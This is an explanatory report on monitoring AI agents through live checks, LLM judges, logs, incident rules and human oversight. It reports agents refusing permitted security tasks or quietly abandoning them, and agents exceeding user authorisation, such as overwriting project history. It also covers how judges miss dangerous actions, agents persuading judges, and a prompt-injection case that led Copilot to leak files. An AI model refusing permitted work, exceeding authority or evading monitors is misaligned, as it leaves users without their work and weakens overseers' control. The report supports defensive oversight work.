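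If a check finds a problem, the software can block the call. Giving the agent a reason helps it try something else. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback. When the agent runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system in its coding agent, Claude Code. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the software ends the process.

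Pausing postpones the decision. The airline could hold unusual refunds for an hour with little inconvenience to the customer, but the same delay could make her miss a last-minute rebooking. Pausing and escalating both depend on someone who will look at the case in time and judge it well.

Another response to a flagged run is for the software to return the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and run it again from there. Dubey (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. It recovered 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled. Rolling back the agent does not reverse a bank transfer, however, so the method would help with refunds only if the run were flagged before the payment.

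### Rules, anomaly detectors and judges

Fixed rules are the simplest type of live check. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested them on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the booking tools execute well-formed calls even if airline policy forbids them. In 78% of the failures with gpt-4o-mini, a small model, the database ended up wrong and there was no error message. They added four "gates", short programs that read the proposed call and the current database, then allow or reject the call. One gate rejects a cancellation if the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken make it ineligible. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger set of runs with new random seeds gave almost the same gain.

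Nearly all of that gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it fired. Another gate was just as predictable but right only 5% of the time, so an airline that installed it would mostly block legitimate requests. Reddy and colleagues chose to let a call through whenever a gate crashes. That keeps the service running, but an airline might prefer to block payments in that case.

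Rules that check only the form of a tool call achieve much less. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that takes a median of seven millionths of a second per run. When researchers corrupted the content of 374 tool calls but kept their form valid, the monitor's error check fired on 3.2% of those runs and on 3.5% of the same tasks without corruption, so it did not help detect this fault.

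Statistical anomaly detectors don't need a rule for each failure. They learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, describes one that uses five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and economic impact. Each score combines several metrics, expressed in standard deviations from their recent averages. The detector compares each score with its own moving average, and also tests all five together by computing

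D² = (S − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (S − μ).

Here S is the list of current scores, μ is the list of their past averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much the scores vary and how they move together. D is the Mahalanobis distance. With five scores, the alarm goes off when D² exceeds about 15.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 1% of normal readings should exceed that value.

An example with two scores shows the advantage of a joint test. Suppose that speed and customer satisfaction usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above average, D² is about 4.4. If speed is two above and satisfaction two below, D² is 40. The 1% threshold for two scores is about 9.2, so only the second case triggers an alarm, even though each score is equally far from its average in both cases.

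Shukla reports that the detector took 5.6 seconds on average to find an agent drifting from its goal, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds, and that false positives fell from 4.5% to 0.9%. These figures come from ten runs on simulated data with injected faults. At a setting that caught 95% of anomalies of all types, the detector wrongly flagged 7.5% of normal readings. Two people also labelled anomalies in 8,400 events from a real assistant, but the paper gives no separate results for those events, and some of its stated time savings contradict each other. The evidence is therefore mostly limited to artificial anomalies in aggregate scores, which a single wrong refund among thousands would barely change.

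Statistical detectors do less well in tests on live agents. Dubey collected 2,823 runs, most of them with small models. In one comparison, a statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of healthy runs. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model and used it on another, it did no better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibration fixed most of this. An airline would therefore have to recalibrate whenever its model changes, and providers sometimes change a model without notice. A fixed check that recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the tool results caught 60% of the same failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. That is encouraging, but 63 runs are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5%.

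A model-based judge is a second language model that reviews what the agent is about to do. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes instructions for one. Before every irreversible action, the judge receives the agent's task, instructions and tools, everything the agent has done so far, and the pending action. The judge can let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. According to its instructions, both needless interventions and missed mistakes count against the judge.

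A judge can account for circumstances that no rule covers, but it also makes errors. The judge Dubey measured caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught every case of the agent drifting from its goal, but only 18% of cases where corrupted information had entered the agent's context. The statistical monitor caught all of the corruption cases, which is a good reason to use both.

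### What a monitor can read

Tool arguments are the easiest thing to monitor because they are exact and structured. Software can check that a call to refund 420 euros on a booking contains a valid number below a limit, but it can't tell from the call alone that the customer paid only 240. Filters built for chatbots are a poor substitute for these checks because they classify text. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. Such a filter classifies the command based on the surrounding words, not on whether the deletion can be undone.

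If the monitor can also read the state of the environment, here the booking database, it can compare the 420 euros with the fare. But it will still approve the refund if the database contains the wrong fare. Access is also a problem, since Partnership on AI found in a later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, that current agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring.

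Many models also write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. This text can expose a mistake that isn't visible in the arguments, for instance if the refund agent writes that it can't find the customer's booking and will use the closest name. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, note that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for monitoring this text for signs of unsafe plans. But the written reasoning may omit what determined the action. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, whose co-authors include several OpenAI researchers, that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

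Giving a judge more information can make it less accurate. The judge in Claude Code sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the judge to approve an action, and removes tool results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic included both, the judge got worse at spotting agents that exceeded their authority. When the judge saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

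Because the judge doesn't receive tool results, it can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a query or made it up. An airline that copied the design would need a separate rule that reads the database to check whether the 420 euros came from the booking record.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the airline's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it will catch 9 or 10 harmful actions and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. Reviewing every alarm, at five minutes each, would take about 84 hours of work a day.

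In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of actions that are harmful, s is the share of harmful actions that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. When π is as small as one in 10,000, almost everything depends on f. Raising s from 95% to 100% would add one real alarm every two days and remove no false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Demonstrating a rate that low would take a test on some 30,000 harmless actions without a single false alarm.

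Engineers can reduce the problem by arranging checks in tiers. In Claude Code, a fixed list lets through tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file. Edits inside the user's project also pass, because version control makes them easy to review. All other actions go through a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage checks the action again, using written reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, Anthropic found that the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% and the two stages together only 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

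Suppose the airline used tiers, with a rule letting through the 90,000 daily actions that are lookups, and that all 10 harmful actions were among the other 10,000. At Anthropic's rates, the fast filter would flag about 850 harmless actions, and the slower judge would clear all but 40 of them. About 8 of the 10 harmful actions would raise an alarm. The airline would get 48 alarms a day instead of about 1,010, and one in six would be real, but about one more harmful action a day would go undetected. The slower judge would run fewer than 900 times a day instead of 100,000. Srikumar and Nguyen report that a similar arrangement cut the computing overhead of another set of Anthropic classifiers from 23% to about 1%.

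These numbers are only an illustration. Anthropic's rates come from coding, and with only 52 harmful actions in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. A request to clean up some proposed code changes, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An airline's judge could make the same mistake when a customer asks the agent to "sort out" her trip.

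The rule that lets lookups through also needs care, since a lookup can supply the data for a later leak. Waghmare and Sufi tested a stricter rule on recorded runs. Once an agent has read any data, the rule requires approval for every action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. It caught all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for a rule that requires approval for every change. It added only nine approval requests to 1,895 in harmless runs. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web page visits as a way to leak data, so the advantage may not apply to agents that don't browse the web.

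Some companies already use live checks by default. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode was now the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI monitors all tool use for misaligned behaviour in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra.

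### Limits on what an agent may do

Critics of live monitoring argue that the airline could restrict the agent instead, by capping each refund at 300 euros and the daily total at 20,000, and allowing payments only to the card that bought the ticket. Such limits take little effort to set up and work the same way however persuasive the customer is. Reddy and colleagues provide some evidence for this view, because their gates added little in a retail setting where the tools already enforced the shop's policy.

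Srikumar, the first-listed author of the Partnership on AI report, and Nguyen reply that limits only work if designers can predict failures, and monitoring is meant to catch the rest. One of their examples is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker email instructions to the assistant and make it send out the user's sensitive files without the user clicking on anything. The assistant needs access to email and documents to do its work, so a limit strict enough to prevent the attack might also have prevented that work. But they don't show that a live monitor would have caught the attack.

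The reply is right about many failures but understates what limits can do. A daily cap of 20,000 euros limits the airline's loss from refunds even if nobody foresaw the cause, but it can't distinguish right refunds from wrong ones below the cap. In the earlier example of the misread policy, 300 mistaken refunds of 240 euros would cost 72,000 euros in a week, yet the agent would have stayed within every limit. A fixed rule would also miss the error unless someone had already encoded the new policy. A judge that reads the policy alongside each refund has a better chance of catching it, and a statistical detector might pick up the rise in refunds. The case for monitoring unforeseen failures therefore rests on judges and anomaly detectors, which also raise the most false alarms.

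Limits need maintenance as well. A sandbox, which confines an agent's actions to an isolated environment, is safe, but Anthropic notes that engineers have to configure it for each new capability and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. *AgentTrust* treats sandboxes as necessary but separate from judging actions, since they constrain where an action runs. The airline has good reason to use both a cap and a monitor, because the cap limits the loss when the monitor misses a wrong refund. If the monitor misses two a day, a cap of 300 euros per refund keeps the daily loss to 600 euros at most.

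## The case for keeping records and reviewing them afterwards

A live monitor has to decide on each refund within seconds, using only what has happened so far. In the week when the refund agent misreads the new policy, each of the 300 mistaken refunds looks reasonable by itself, because the customer and booking are real and the amount is below the cap. But someone who reads thirty of those conversations on Friday will notice that the agent keeps citing the same clause and misreading it. Advocates of retrospective monitoring want companies to review conversations together in this way.

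Reviewing records afterwards doesn't delay customers. A reviewer can spend an hour on a case that a live check must settle almost at once, and can ask a lawyer what a clause means. By then a bank may also have returned a payment, or a passenger may have complained, which gives the reviewer some of the ground truth that live monitoring lacks. The same records help engineers find out which instruction misled the agent, and if a passenger sues, they show what the agent told her and on what basis. The drawback is that any money lost has already gone, so the review can only prevent further losses or help to recover past ones.

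How much someone has to read depends on the kind of error. If a share q of refunds is wrong, a random sample of n refunds contains at least one wrong refund with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If the airline paid 3,000 refunds that week, a tenth of them were the 300 mistaken ones, and a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. A single refund to the wrong passenger would have less than a 2% chance of being in that sample. Reading a sample therefore works well for finding recurring faults. To find isolated ones, the airline needs to search every record with software or learn from a complaint where to look.

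### What a useful record contains

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent observability what to track first* advises engineers to worry less about uptime and more about reconstructing what an agent did during a run, in what order, why, and at what cost.

Kirgis and colleagues divide the log of a test run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, including its instructions, its tools and any hidden instructions from the model's provider. The execution is the sequence of reasoning, tool calls, results and error messages. The outputs are the final result and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader saw and how it decided, because graders make mistakes. A live agent's record should also include the changes the agent made in other systems and any approvals by people. The table shows why the airline would want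 each part if its agent refunded 420 euros to a customer who had paid 240.

| Part of the record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Instructions, with the policy text in force that day | Did the agent break a rule, or follow a badly written one? |
| Versions of the model and scaffold, and the permitted tools | Did an update change how the agent behaves? |
| Tool calls with their arguments and full results | Did the booking system return 420, or did the agent make it up? |
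| Booking and payment data before and after each change | What does the airline have to reverse? |
| Approvals, with the information the approver saw | Could the person who approved 420 euros have known that the fare was 240? |

Many of these questions can't be answered if the software records only that each call succeeded. Even the inputs can be hard to reconstruct, because they come from several places. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent cheated. The evaluator needs the agent's full instructions, because they may have allowed an action that looks like a shortcut.

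Tool results can also reveal faults in the test itself. The error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave the models a clue that they were being tested. Researchers discovered this only later. A log of only the agent's own messages would have omitted the path.

### Joining records from several services

Engineers use a trace to reassemble the scattered records of one refund. The trace gives the whole run one identifier and records each operation, such as a call to the model or a search of the bookings, as a span. Each span has its own identifier, its start and end times, and the identifier of the operation that caused it. If every service passes these identifiers on with its requests, software can later arrange the spans into a tree that shows which operation led to which.

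The identifiers that travel with a request are called the trace context. They can get lost when an agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The refund request must carry the trace context, and the server behind the tool must read it and pass it on. Otherwise the airline has two unconnected records and must match them by time and amount. Mistakes would be likely after a cancelled flight, when many passengers receive similar refunds within an hour.

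The services also need to describe the same things in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets standards for logs, traces and measurements, is working on shared names and structures for agents. Its *AI Agent Observability* describes a first draft for individual agents and a plan for a common convention across frameworks such as CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph, which could each add their own fields. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project has since standardised spans for model calls and agent operations. Proposals to extend the coverage of tool calls were still in progress, even though the refund agent moves money through those calls.

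A standard format doesn't help if the software never creates the record, and Partnership on AI found this gap in agent frameworks. Of the 165 engineers, developers and technical leads at large organisations surveyed for Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), only 47% said they could easily trace a failure from end to end. Blind spots in the agent's own behaviour, such as how it used tools or interacted with other agents, were reported by 62%. Monte Carlo sells monitoring software and benefits from such findings, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the broad agreement with Partnership on AI.

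However well the airline traces its own systems, it can log only what it sent to the payment processor and what came back, not how the processor reached its decision. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the companies involved don't share this data. They propose an industry-wide format for recording which model was called, which tools it invoked and what data it accessed. The airline would still need contracts that require its suppliers to keep those records and hand them over after a failure.

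### Storage and personal data

Complete records are expensive. In a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, reported in IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026), 57% said that their telemetry, the data that systems send out about their own operation, had cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. The figure isn't specific to agents, and Splunk, which is part of Cisco, sells tools for managing telemetry. But Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that sign up its customers.

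They recommend recording less detail overall and more for high-stakes uses, and they cite network security, where operators may log only one data packet in a thousand. That rate would be far too low for finding rare harms. If 10 of the agents' 100,000 daily actions are harmful, the airline would record one harmful action about every 100 days, without the steps that led to it. The airline should sample whole runs instead. It could hold each record until the run ends, keep it in full if the agent moved money or changed a booking, and keep only a small share of the runs in which the agent just answered questions. The policy error would stay visible, because every mistaken refund involves a payment.

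Fuller records reveal more about customers. A refund log may include a passenger's name, her card details and the illness that made her cancel. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, advise researchers to filter out personal information when they prepare logs for analysis. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. If the airline deletes every name, though, a reviewer can no longer tell that the agent confused two passengers with the same name. Replacing each passenger's name with a consistent code preserves that evidence, provided that the airline stores the key separately and decides in advance who may use it.

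### How log analysis works

AAIF describes logs as easy to produce but hard to read at volume, so reviewers need a method. Dubois and colleagues, who work at organisations including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, set out seven steps, in which analysts define the purpose, organise the logs into a database, read some of them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. A scanner is any automated method for finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with written instructions. Kirgis and colleagues condense much of this into four principles: decide what the analysis should establish, check that the logs contain what it needs, validate the labels against human judgment, and measure how the labels relate to outcomes.

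Dubois and colleagues illustrate their steps with a real case: agents had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 computer security challenges, and the team wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked properly. They first removed empty and incomplete runs from the database. That suited their purpose, but the airline should keep such runs, because a run that broke off after a payment may be the one in which the agent paid twice.

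When the team read some of the low-scoring runs, they found agents that declined to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. They then looked specifically for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. The team therefore wrote a rubric that sorted runs into four categories: the agent tried in earnest, hesitated but made progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused persistently and never attempted it. A language model applied the rubric to entire runs, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials the model sometimes carried on with the security challenge instead of labelling the run, until the team made its instructions clearer.

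The team then compared the scanner with human labels on 400 runs. The scanner chose the correct category 99% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.998 on the simpler question of whether the agent had refused. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that are flagged), and a perfect score is 1.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher assigned the labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the scanner was GPT-5 or Sonnet 4. After looking at the results, the team widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandoned a task as unsolvable, then checked the new definition on the same runs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a rubric on runs that weren't used to refine it, because otherwise analysts may fit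 it to the peculiarities of their sample.

Kirgis and colleagues wrote a rubric to detect customer service runs in which the customer talks the agent into breaking policy. A run counts only if a clear policy forbids the request, the customer pushes for an exception, and the agent gives in because of that pressure. The rubric excludes an airline's agent that wrongly cancels a booking at the first request, even though that also breaks policy. Separating the two faults helps the airline because they need different fixes.

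Judges are much less reliable on such questions. Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify badly specified tasks in τ-bench's airline set and compared its answers with their own. It flagged 23 of the 25 tasks they considered flawed, but also 12 of the 25 they considered sound, so only 66% of its flags were correct. If only 5% of the tasks had been flawed, the same error rates would have made fewer than one flag in ten correct. People also disagree with each other on these questions. A separate team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and its verdicts differed from those of Kirgis and colleagues on nine of them.

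How much these errors matter depends on the purpose of the analysis. If the airline wants to know whether its agent ever deleted a customer's booking, a person can check each of the few flagged runs, so false alarms do little harm and the analysts should concentrate on avoiding misses. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reviewing a sample of the runs that the scanner didn't flag. If the airline wants to estimate how often customers talk the agent into refunds, both false alarms and misses distort the estimate.

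A scanner sometimes reports content that isn't in the log, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making it cite the relevant lines. They also suggest validating the scanner again whenever its underlying model changes, and splitting long logs, because models tend to overlook material in the middle. Some models favour their own outputs or those of similar models, so an airline whose agent and scanner use the same model should check for that bias.

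The last step is to relate the labels to results. Suppose the agent skipped rereading the policy in 100 of 1,000 reviewed runs and paid a wrong refund in 20 of those, compared with 45 of the other 900. The error rates are 20% and 5%, so the risk ratio is 4. This doesn't prove that skipping the policy caused the errors, because the agent may skip it more often in long, complicated conversations that would have gone wrong anyway. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical controls for such differences and warn against causal claims without an experiment. The airline could run one by making the agent reread the policy in a random half of its test conversations.

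Critics object that a language model reading a very long log has the same weaknesses as the agent that produced it, and that someone would then have to evaluate that model too. They add that the reading is expensive and the money might be better spent on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a finished record is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is plausible for narrow questions such as refusals, but GPT-5's 12 false alarms show that it doesn't hold for every question. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that reading a few logs closely is more useful than additional runs. This is reasonable when nobody has read any logs yet, since more runs of a faulty test only measure the fault more precisely.

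### Sorting the findings and locating the fault

Automated review can produce more findings than people can investigate. Boston and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Reins AI, sort findings with a method adapted from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers in aerospace and medical devices use to rank possible failures. They assign each finding one of four levels of severity:

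- L1, catastrophic: the failure compromises the whole process, and automated processing stops.
- L2, critical: the results are materially wrong, and a person reviews them before anyone relies on them.
- L3, marginal: the results are worse but usable, and people check a sample.
- L4, negligible: software deals with the finding, or it waits.

They tested the method on an early-stage system for auditing company accounts. They ran the system 220 times on invented documents, with an error planted in the documents for 100 of those runs. Their monitors produced 10,453 findings. The sorting rules sent 243 of these to people and the rest to automated tracking, which reduced the number people had to examine by a factor of 43.

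The reduction is less impressive than it looks, because 220 of the 243 findings came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden files as missing documents. People would have received only 23 findings about the system itself. Another 10,057 findings arose because the system treated every document as an invoice. The system also failed to pass related documents to the stage meant to compare them, and together these defects made runs with planted errors indistinguishable from runs without them. Yet the monitor for the invoice problem rated each of its findings L3, so the rules sent all of them to automated tracking. An airline that copied the method should group findings by likely cause before rating them, so that thousands of marginal findings with the same cause reach a person as one serious defect.

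The variation in the number of findings between runs helps with that grouping. Boston and colleagues measured it with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.02 for the invoice findings, which appeared in almost equal numbers in every run, and 1.25 for findings from monitors that compared runs. A nearly constant number suggests a fault in how the system is built, while a variable one suggests a fault that depends on the case, so the reviewer has to read individual runs. This comparison needs no answer key, so the airline could use it on live records.

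Once the airline has chosen a failure to repair, it has to find the step that caused it. That step can come long before the visible damage, as it did in many of the runs that Wang and colleagues traced. Dubois and colleagues suggest having a language model search the log for where the agent departed from a known correct solution. The departure it finds may not have caused the failure, because some departures are harmless, such as reading the policy before checking the customer's identity.

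Engineers can test the suspected step on the copy of the booking system. They restore everything to the moment before that step, substitute the right action and let the agent continue. Because a model's output varies, they need to repeat the continuation with and without the correction. If the refund comes out right in 18 of 20 continuations with the correction and 3 of 20 without it, the original step probably caused the wrong refund. This works only if the record contains what the agent had read and the state of the bookings just before that step.

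### Records and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties for high-risk AI systems, once its rules for those systems apply. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens the airline's job applicants generally would. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it.

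| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically log events throughout its lifetime, in order to identify risks and support monitoring |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period, monitor the system in use, and report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first |
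| 72 | Provider | Actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them |

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The reporting deadline falls to ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. During its investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This is a good reason to save a copy of an agent's memory at once, because continued use may overwrite the evidence.

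These deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't guarantee that anyone discovers it quickly. If the applicant-screening agent rejects women unfairly and nobody examines the pattern for a year, the 15 days may start only then. The duty to collect and analyse performance data should shorten that delay, but the Act sets no fixed interval for reviewing logs. A company that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum may have deleted half of the evidence by the time someone looks.

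Article 12 also leaves most of the log's contents open. It sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. For the screening agent, the Act does not specify whether the log must include every tool result or the exact instructions. The Act also requires a company to keep only the logs under its control, so the airline could keep its share for years and still be unable to reconstruct why the agent rejected an applicant.

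## What people mean by a human in the loop

A review after a refund has been paid comes too late to stop it, so many people want a person to decide before an agent acts. They usually call this keeping a human in the loop. Hardly anyone objects to the idea, partly because the phrase covers so many arrangements. An airline could use it for a clerk who approves every refund, a supervisor who watches refunds go out and can stop them, or a manager who set the spending limits beforehand. Each sees different things and can prevent different errors.

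### Where the phrase comes from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines a human in the loop broadly, as someone who actively takes part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. It traces the current usage of the term to three older fields.

In aviation, the human is someone, such as a pilot, who oversees automated flight and must step in before it causes harm. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the human authorises the use of force. In machine learning, the human supplies labels or corrections that engineers use to train the model. A customer who gives the refund agent three stars out of five is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but her rating can't stop a refund.

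Mitchell and colleagues argue that the person who uses an agent now fills all three roles. A clerk who clicks "approve" on a refund is supposed to prevent a mistake and authorise the payment, and her click may also become training data. These roles can conflict. If developers treat every approval as a sign that the agent did well, a clerk who approves without reading rewards the agent for summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't report a case of it.

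### Levels of automation and autonomy

Engineers have long described human involvement as a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation in 1978 for the remote control of underwater equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts how Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model of types and levels of automation. In the version Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer at level 5 acts only if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it makes every decision and acts without involving the person.

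Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of inattention. At level 5, the airline requires the clerk's approval, so the customer waits for her money if the clerk is at lunch. At level 6, the airline holds each refund for an hour and then pays it unless the clerk objects, so a wrong refund can go through while the clerk is away.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for current agents by the user's role. An operator (level 1) directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (level 2) shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant (level 3) gives feedback on the agent's plan and can ask for changes, but may have no way to take over. An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or sign-off on a consequential action. An observer (level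 5) can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't give the agent any other instruction.

The developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy on this scale, and that choice is separate from how capable the agent is. The airline could run the same model with the same tools at level 2 or level 5. Two levels can still carry much the same risk, because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that can complete a dangerous task after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

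The scale doesn't show whether a responsible human is involved. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. For the refund agent, the user is the customer. If the agent asks her to confirm a 420-euro refund on a 240-euro fare, she counts as an approver but has little reason to object. Zhu and Cai avoid this confusion by distinguishing the party that delegates authority (here the airline), the person who operates or supervises the system, and the people it affects.

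The same label can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. In one, a "consultant" is an AI system that contributes only when a person calls on it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, and the agent takes the initiative. A company that reports a "consultant" arrangement could therefore mean either of two nearly opposite things.

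### Where a person can enter

It is often clearer to say when a person enters the process. The table follows one refund from the airline's instructions to a later complaint.

| Point of entry | What the person can see | What is still hidden | What she can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The task, the permissions and the limits | Individual customers and amounts | The agent's whole remit |
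| Approving the plan | The intended steps and their order | The results of those steps | Missing, unnecessary or badly ordered steps |
| Confirming an action | The exact call, such as 420 euros to a certain card | The fare, unless the screen shows it | Whether this payment goes out |
| Watching | Calls and results as they happen | Anything that passes too quickly to read | The steps that remain |
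| Inspecting the result | The payment and the message to the customer | How the agent arrived at them, unless she opens the log | The payment, if the airline can still cancel it |
| Investigating an incident | The log, the complaint and often the true fare | Anything the software didn't record | Later runs, and perhaps the loss |

Approving a plan can't catch a wrong argument in a later tool call, because the argument doesn't exist yet. Suppose the refund agent proposes to look up the booking, check the policy and refund the fare. The clerk approves this sensible plan. The agent then looks up the booking, and the system returns 420 euros when the customer paid 240. One can write the plan as a rule,

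refund = fare returned by the booking system,

and the clerk approved the rule without knowing the number that would go into it. The plan reads exactly the same whether the system returns 240 or 420, so she couldn't have told the two cases apart however carefully she read it. The same applies if the system returns the right fare and the agent copies it wrongly. Mitchell and colleagues list calls to real tools with incorrect parameters among the common errors of agents. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

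Confirming each action has the opposite weakness. If the agent never checked the policy, the clerk may see only a real customer, a valid card and a plausible amount, whereas the plan would have shown that a step was missing. An airline that wants to catch both kinds of error needs a check at both points, although software could do part of the second. The clerk could approve the plan on the condition that the refund equals the recorded fare, and a fixed rule could then compare the two amounts before payment.

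The clerk's power at each point also depends on the design. At level 3 of the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user reviews the plan and the agent revises it. At level 4, the agent may display the same plan only for information and carry on, so the two products could look identical in a screenshot.

### Four definitions

Apart from statutory tests, people who disagree about whether a system has a human in the loop usually use one of four definitions.

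The definition that is strictest in form requires a person to approve every consequential action before the agent takes it. Waghmare and Sufi follow this approach when they propose that an agent should never take an irreversible action on its own. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme with one level at which an agent may proceed only after human approval, although the scheme also accepts an "equivalent external confirmation". The best argument for this definition is that requiring approval can prevent a harm entirely, and the agent does not act if nobody answers. Approval also leaves a record of who decided.

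However, approving 3,000 refunds a week at two minutes each would take 100 hours. Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues describe users listing these actions in advance, but warn that an agent may not reliably recognise them by itself. The definition also wrongly counts a clerk as being in the loop when she approves the 420-euro refund after seeing only a name and an amount, with no way of knowing that the fare was 240 euros.

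Others count a person who supervises the system and can interrupt it, which many engineers and military writers call a human on the loop. The best argument for this view is that some decisions happen too fast for individual approval. A crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles may not have time to approve each interception, but can still stop the system if it starts firing at the wrong things. In an office, supervision also lets one person oversee more work than she could approve item by item.

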